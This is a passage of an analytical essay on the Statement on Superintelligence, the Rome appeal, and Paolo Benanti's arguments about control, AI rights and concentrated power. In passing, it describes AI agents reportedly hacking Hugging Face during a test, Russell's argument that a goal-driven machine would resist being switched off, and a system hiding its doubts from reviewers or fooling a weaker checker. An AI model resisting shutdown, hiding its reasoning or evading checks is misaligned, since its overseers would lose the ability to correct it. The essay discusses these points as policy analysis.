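Critics objected most sharply to enforcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, collected the main exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, called the Statement counterproductive. He argued that a real ban would need global coordination, and that a world body strong enough to impose it could be worse than the problem. He also disliked the conditions, writing that a call never to build superintelligence would not have bothered him, but that he could not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

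The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball by defending broad statements of intent as a first step, with detailed plans to follow. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. He is right, and the difficulty of implementation is a serious problem for the Statement as a policy, but less of one if the aim is only to show how many people object. Mowshowitz added that critics who think superintelligence is far off should expect a sensible ban to have little effect for years.

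In Compact, Jones argues that national laws, Church documents and non-binding international statements together created a taboo against human cloning that has largely held, which suggests that a technology can be restrained without a powerful world body. But human cloning never promised profits or military advantages like those that governments and companies expect from AI, so a taboo on superintelligence would be under much more strain. The Rome appeal instead calls for a treaty and an oversight body. This settles who would enforce the ban, but leaves the appeal open to Ball's objection about concentrated power.

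In the press release, Stuart Russell defended the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. That describes the scientific condition reasonably well but the public condition poorly, because a system that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it. Tegmark said in the same release that experts "want to ban it".

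Walter Ferri, writing for L'Indipendente, objected that superintelligence was out of scientific reach and that the Statement distracted from existing problems. Harrison Dupré noted that chatbots were already spreading misinformation and harming some users' mental health. The objection about distraction applies much less to the Rome appeal, which is mostly about such problems. Ferri's confidence that the danger is remote also looks less justified now. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. Those agents were not superintelligent, but the incident made loss of control look less hypothetical.

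### What has come of them by late 2026

The Rome appeal has had little visible effect. The drafters planned to let anyone sign on a public platform and to take the signatures to international institutions, but it is unclear whether the platform ever opened. The published list adds only three endorsers to the 18 drafters: Ressa, the physicist Giorgio Parisi and the philosopher Miguel Benasayag.

Boersch wrote that the group would meet again at the Vatican in July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear risk. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that a conference on that subject took place there from 14 to 16 July and led to a "Rome Declaration". In this declaration, which is separate from the Rome appeal, Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations.

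Far more people signed the Statement. It had over 800 signatures at its launch and almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025. Later totals conflict. The Statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in its list of open letters. The larger figure is probably more recent, because the Institute's list also includes the declaration from March 2026 and the smaller figure is not far above the October total.

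No government appears to have adopted the prohibition. At the UN in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. His refusal matters a great deal because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their main competitors are American. According to Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Altman and Amodei, who had not signed the Statement, proposed that on-site inspectors test their companies' systems. This would give outsiders some oversight but fall well short of a ban.

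The institute has meanwhile become more specific about enforcement. Aguirre, now its president, wants every country to license AI companies before they develop or release a system, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Brakel, the institute's policy director, asks governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China.

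## What danger does Benanti see in superintelligence?

Benanti's opinion essay *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* explains why he wants superintelligence to wait. Transformer, an online publication about AI, had published it by early February 2026. His main fear in the essay is that people will lose the power to direct their own affairs, and he does not mention extinction.

Benanti writes as a preacher more than as a logician, but his argument runs roughly like this:

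1. Human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation towards truth and beauty. For Christians these are qualities of the soul, and computation cannot produce them.
2. However well a machine imitates these qualities, it has no claim to authority over people. It must remain a tool and never become "a master".
3. It is "morally unacceptable" to build systems that people cannot control, or to hand too many critical decisions to machines.
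4. Superintelligence might be a system that people cannot control.
5. Nobody should therefore develop it without a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and clear public consent.

Benanti leaves the fourth step implicit and does not explain how a system might escape control. Stuart Russell, who helped draft the Rome appeal, gives a well-known explanation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and the machine needs no malice or consciousness. Researchers disagree about how likely such behaviour is in practice, but Benanti's argument depends only on its being a serious possibility, since he puts the burden of proof on the developers.

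### Losing control and giving it away

Benanti fears "the eclipse of human agency" and a future that leaves people "redundant, disenfranchised, or spiritually devalued". When he writes about death, he means machines that decide whom to kill in war or whom to treat in hospital. He therefore judges success differently from someone who worries mainly about extinction. A superintelligence that harmed nobody, but ran the hospitals, courts and tax system so well that ministers approved whatever it recommended, would still be the "new, lifeless authority" he warns against.

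His two conditions do not fully protect against that outcome. Scientists might establish that people could switch the system off, but they could not guarantee that anyone would want to. The public might also consent to the arrangement, especially if hospitals and other services were good. Both conditions would then be met with the machine in charge. Benanti does not say what should happen in that case. He calls it a moral imperative that AI remain a tool, so he would presumably object even to a popular machine government, which would mean that he considers public consent necessary but not sufficient.

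### What the soul does in the argument

We can't infer limits on what machines can do from the claim that they lack a soul. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, though nobody thinks they are wise. A reader commenting on Benanti's essay similarly objected that even if humans have souls and AI systems do not, we don't know exactly what souls do, so we can't use them to predict what AI will be unable to do.

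Benanti doesn't quite make that mistake. He allows that the imitation of intelligence may become very sophisticated, and he would have little reason to delay superintelligence if he thought a machine without a soul could never achieve it. He thinks it would be wrong for people to obey a machine because it has no soul, but the lack of a soul is not evidence that the machine would be weak or dangerous.

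The case for waiting therefore has to rest on control. People who do not believe in souls can accept all of that case, so more people can share it. Putting the soul first is risky, though, because some readers may conclude that a mere imitation of intelligence cannot threaten them.

### Rights for machines

Benanti's view of the mind matters much more to his position on AI rights. He writes that AI systems must remain "legal objects, never subjects", since rights should belong only to "those capable of duties and moral reflection". He adds that subjective experience is "likely not a Turing-computable problem". A problem is Turing-computable if a computer with enough time and memory could solve it by following a fixed procedure. If experience can't be computed this way, more computing power alone will never produce a machine that feels anything.

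But Benanti says only that this is "likely", while his rule against rights has no exceptions. Another objection beneath the essay was that it is unwise to torture something just because you think it has no soul. The philosopher Jonathan Birch developed this idea much more fully in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which argues for proportionate precautions whenever there is a realistic possibility that a being can feel. Even a small chance that an AI system can feel could matter a great deal if companies run millions of copies of it.

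The test of duties and moral reflection has a different problem. Newborn babies have no duties and cannot reflect morally, and neither can some people with advanced dementia, yet the Catholic Church insists that they have full human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, states that a person's worth does not depend on particular skills. Benanti could coherently reply that rights come from being human, but then the capacity for duties would no longer be the reason for refusing rights to machines.

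None of this shows that AI systems should have rights. The Catechism teaches that making animals suffer needlessly is contrary to human dignity, without treating animals as persons. Lawmakers could similarly forbid cruelty to AI systems while still treating them as legal objects. People would also lose one of the main ways to control a machine if a court gave it a right not to be switched off.

Another of Benanti's reasons is that he wants responsibility to stay with the developers, companies and governments that create AI systems. If a system were a legal person, its developer might let it take the blame for an accident and pay the damages. That worry would remain even if machines turned out to have feelings.

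### "Natural stupidity"

Benanti often sounds calmer in interviews than in the essay. Panettiere (2023) interviewed him for the Italian newspaper group Quotidiano Nazionale that November, just after a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. Benanti said people should fear natural stupidity more than artificial intelligence, because stupidity can turn an instrument of opportunity into a deadly weapon.

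He used "stupidity" to mean a kind of short-sightedness, in which people chasing an immediate advantage, or acting out of selfishness, may fail to see the enormous damage they do to others. His example was machine-made text and images that nobody can tell from human work, which can change public opinion or persuade people to act against their own interests. He wanted education that teaches people to look for the truth, laws against manipulation by machines, and physical places where people can discuss what they have read, like the squares of medieval towns.

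In the same interview he said that higher productivity from AI would not necessarily reduce employment, and added, "Let's avoid catastrophism." He was talking about jobs, so the remark is poor evidence of what he thought about superintelligence. The next month he gave Vatican media a much gloomier forecast for office workers.

The line about stupidity reappeared almost three years later, when AI executives were themselves warning about AI. Il Post's *Ora anche i capi delle aziende di AI dicono che bisogna stare* (2026) reported on 12 September that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wanted to slow the development of AI so that people could assess its risks. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call, according to il Giornale's *Rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli Ai* (2026).

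Two days later the Italian news site Open ran an article on how far to trust these warnings, with a quotation from Benanti in the headline: "I fear natural stupidity more." The opening, reproduced in Zazoom's *L'apocalisse con l'AI quanto c'è da fidarsi degli allarmi delle Big Tech* (2026), asks why the companies don't stop if the danger to humanity is so concrete, and suggests that their appeals may be advertising. Benanti's quotation fits the journalist's suspicions, but in it he does not accuse Amodei of insincerity or deny that the danger exists. He had used almost the same words in 2023, so this is probably a favourite saying more than a considered verdict on Amodei's proposal. By the time the article appeared, he had already signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, a stronger demand than the slowdown Amodei was asking for.

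Benanti took a similar tone at a public event in Tuscany that summer. La Nazione (2026) headlined its August report with his view that people should neither sanctify nor demonise AI, because it is a tool. In the essay, he writes that AI must *remain* a tool, which implies that it could become something else.

### Power in a few hands

The danger Benanti has discussed most in 2026 is the concentration of computing power in a few private companies, the theme of his book *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"). *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, a newspaper review of the book, describes "computational power" as a new form of power that reaches further into people's lives than older forms because it is harder to see.

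He explained the idea to Decode39 by comparing AI to nineteenth-century industry. Benanti said Pope Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on labour, because industry had put the living and working conditions of millions of people under the control of a few who answered to nobody, not to criticise steam engines. Benanti thinks AI is having a similar effect on access to work, information, justice and healthcare. He said people can feel a changing climate but are slower to recognise the harm of algorithmic power, because it gratifies its users and looks like everyday convenience. He called this "a description of the present", not a futuristic prediction.

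Benanti also objects to how some in the technology world justify this power. In *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti*, published in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore in May 2026, he argued that one current in the industry promotes its agenda in the language of democratisation, decentralisation and free expression while eroding democratic institutions in practice. He thinks this is no accident, because the language of rights and participation carries a radical right-wing ideology.

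His other recent book, *Il caso Guillou*, is about Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States imposed sanctions on Guillou in 2025 after he helped issue arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and other Israeli leaders. Zazoom's *Padre Benanti* (2026), which carries the start of an interview about the book, reports that he lost access to Google, WhatsApp, Airbnb, his Visa and Mastercard cards, and bank transfers through Swift. The headline quotes Benanti as saying that big technology companies are more powerful than states. The case is good evidence of how much a person depends on a few private networks, but weaker evidence for the headline, because a state cut Guillou off by using its power over companies.

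### Does he hold one view or two?

Benanti's calmer remarks seem to conflict with his signature. If natural stupidity is the greater danger, and the main problem is who owns the computers, it seems odd to call for a ban on one kind of machine. His comparison of AI to a club fits a chatbot that somebody uses to spread lies. It fits superintelligence much less well, because he defines that in the essay as "agentic technologies" that surpass human faculties, and such systems could choose their own targets.

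There is a good case, however, that he holds a single view, in which the danger comes from human choices. The essay condemns "an irresponsible race that prioritizes technological supremacy over human freedom". A company that joins such a race for an immediate advantage, without seeing the harm it may do to others, is doing exactly what he called stupidity in 2023. A prohibition also addresses human choices, since it restrains the companies that would build superintelligence. He used the line about stupidity two years before he signed and again a year after, so he doesn't seem to have adopted the cause in 2025 and then abandoned it.

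The second reading is more convincing, but it leaves part of the difficulty unresolved. Suppose a careful, well-meaning company built a superintelligence and still lost control of it. One could blame the company for taking the risk, but nobody would have misused a tool. Both texts that Benanti signed require proof of control from everybody, however wise or well-meaning, which makes sense only if the machine itself might be dangerous. By signing them, he committed himself to more on this point than he does in his interviews.

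His worry about concentrated power also complicates the case for a ban. Giving more countries and companies the means to build advanced AI could spread that power, but it would make a ban harder to enforce because inspectors would have more laboratories to watch. Restricting development to a few licensed companies would make inspection easier but leave those companies even more powerful. The Rome appeal calls for both an oversight body and a rule against monopolising AI's benefits, so Benanti evidently wants to avoid both outcomes, though he has not explained in any detail how to do so.

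### Could algorethics restrain a superintelligence?

Benanti repeats some of the demands of algorethics in the essay, though he does not use the word. He writes that developers must make safety, transparency and ethics "core architectural principles", and that they cannot hide behind the "black box" complexity of their inventions. This is reasonable as a rule about blame, but a company could accept full responsibility for a system that it still did not understand.

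Human review has the same weakness. The loan officers in the earlier example halved the software's mistakes in the middle band because they understood the cases and could judge for themselves. If they could no longer follow the cases and guessed, they would be wrong about half the time, which is worse than the software alone. Superintelligence would put people in this position on almost every subject, because by definition it would outperform everyone. Amodei's warning in September 2026 was partly about this. Il Giornale quotes the concern that AI's growing ability to improve itself, if uncontrolled, "could exceed our ability to understand".

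Benanti's proposal that machines refer doubtful cases to a person also depends on the machine reporting its doubts honestly. A loan program has no reason to hide them, but a system that pursues its own goals might do so if it expected a person to overrule it. The reviewer would then never see the cases that mattered most.

Defenders of algorethics could point out that the reviewers need not work alone. Developers can use simpler AI systems, which people understand better, to check the work of stronger ones. They can also limit what a system can do, for example by denying it access to bank accounts and laboratory equipment. These methods may well help with current systems. Before relying on them for superintelligence, someone would have to show that the checker could not be fooled and that the limits would hold. This requirement is very close to the scientific consensus called for in the two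 2025 texts.

Algorethics as a set of design rules therefore cannot replace the prohibition, because transparency and human review only work on a system that people can understand and overrule. The political side of algorethics still applies. Benanti has always wanted the public to share in decisions about technology, and requiring public consent before anyone builds a superintelligence would involve people while they still have a choice.

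### What the Church has taught

The essay's title presents it as the view of the Catholic Church, but Transformer labelled it as opinion, and Benanti does not cite a pope or a Vatican document in it. Many of its demands come from the Rome appeal, including the ban on lethal decisions by machines and the right to live free of AI. The essay is good evidence of what Benanti thinks, but the two main texts for the Church's teaching are *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*.

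*Antiqua et Nova*, issued jointly by the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture, briefly mentions superintelligence as something that some people think could follow from AI able to perform any task within the scope of the human mind. It notes that others fear this development, even if hypothetical, could eclipse the human person. The document discusses "existential risk" in a passage on war, where it says that it is a small step from machines that kill autonomously to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some researchers therefore fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself. It says this danger "demands serious attention". Following Pope Francis, it endorses a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but it does not call for a ban on superintelligence.

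*Antiqua et Nova* is thus more explicit about extinction than Benanti's essay, but less demanding about superintelligence. It also shares his premise about the mind, describing AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

*Magnifica Humanitas* carries more authority because it is a papal encyclical. Decode39 quotes Pope Leo XIV's warning in it that humanity "must neither be replaced nor surpassed". Taken literally, "surpassed" would rule out superintelligence whatever scientists or the public thought, which goes further than the texts Benanti signed. But Leo may well mean human dignity rather than performance, since machines already surpass people at many tasks. He also wants to "disarm" AI, which Decode39 explains as removing it from the logic of profit and efficiency. He asks for robust laws, independent oversight and informed users, which would regulate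 AI but do not amount to a conditional ban on developing superintelligence.

When Benanti explained the encyclical to Decode39, he talked about surveillance and democratic control of algorithms, and said a few private companies should not treat data and platforms as their exclusive property. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction, or present the encyclical as support for the call for a prohibition that he had signed the year before.
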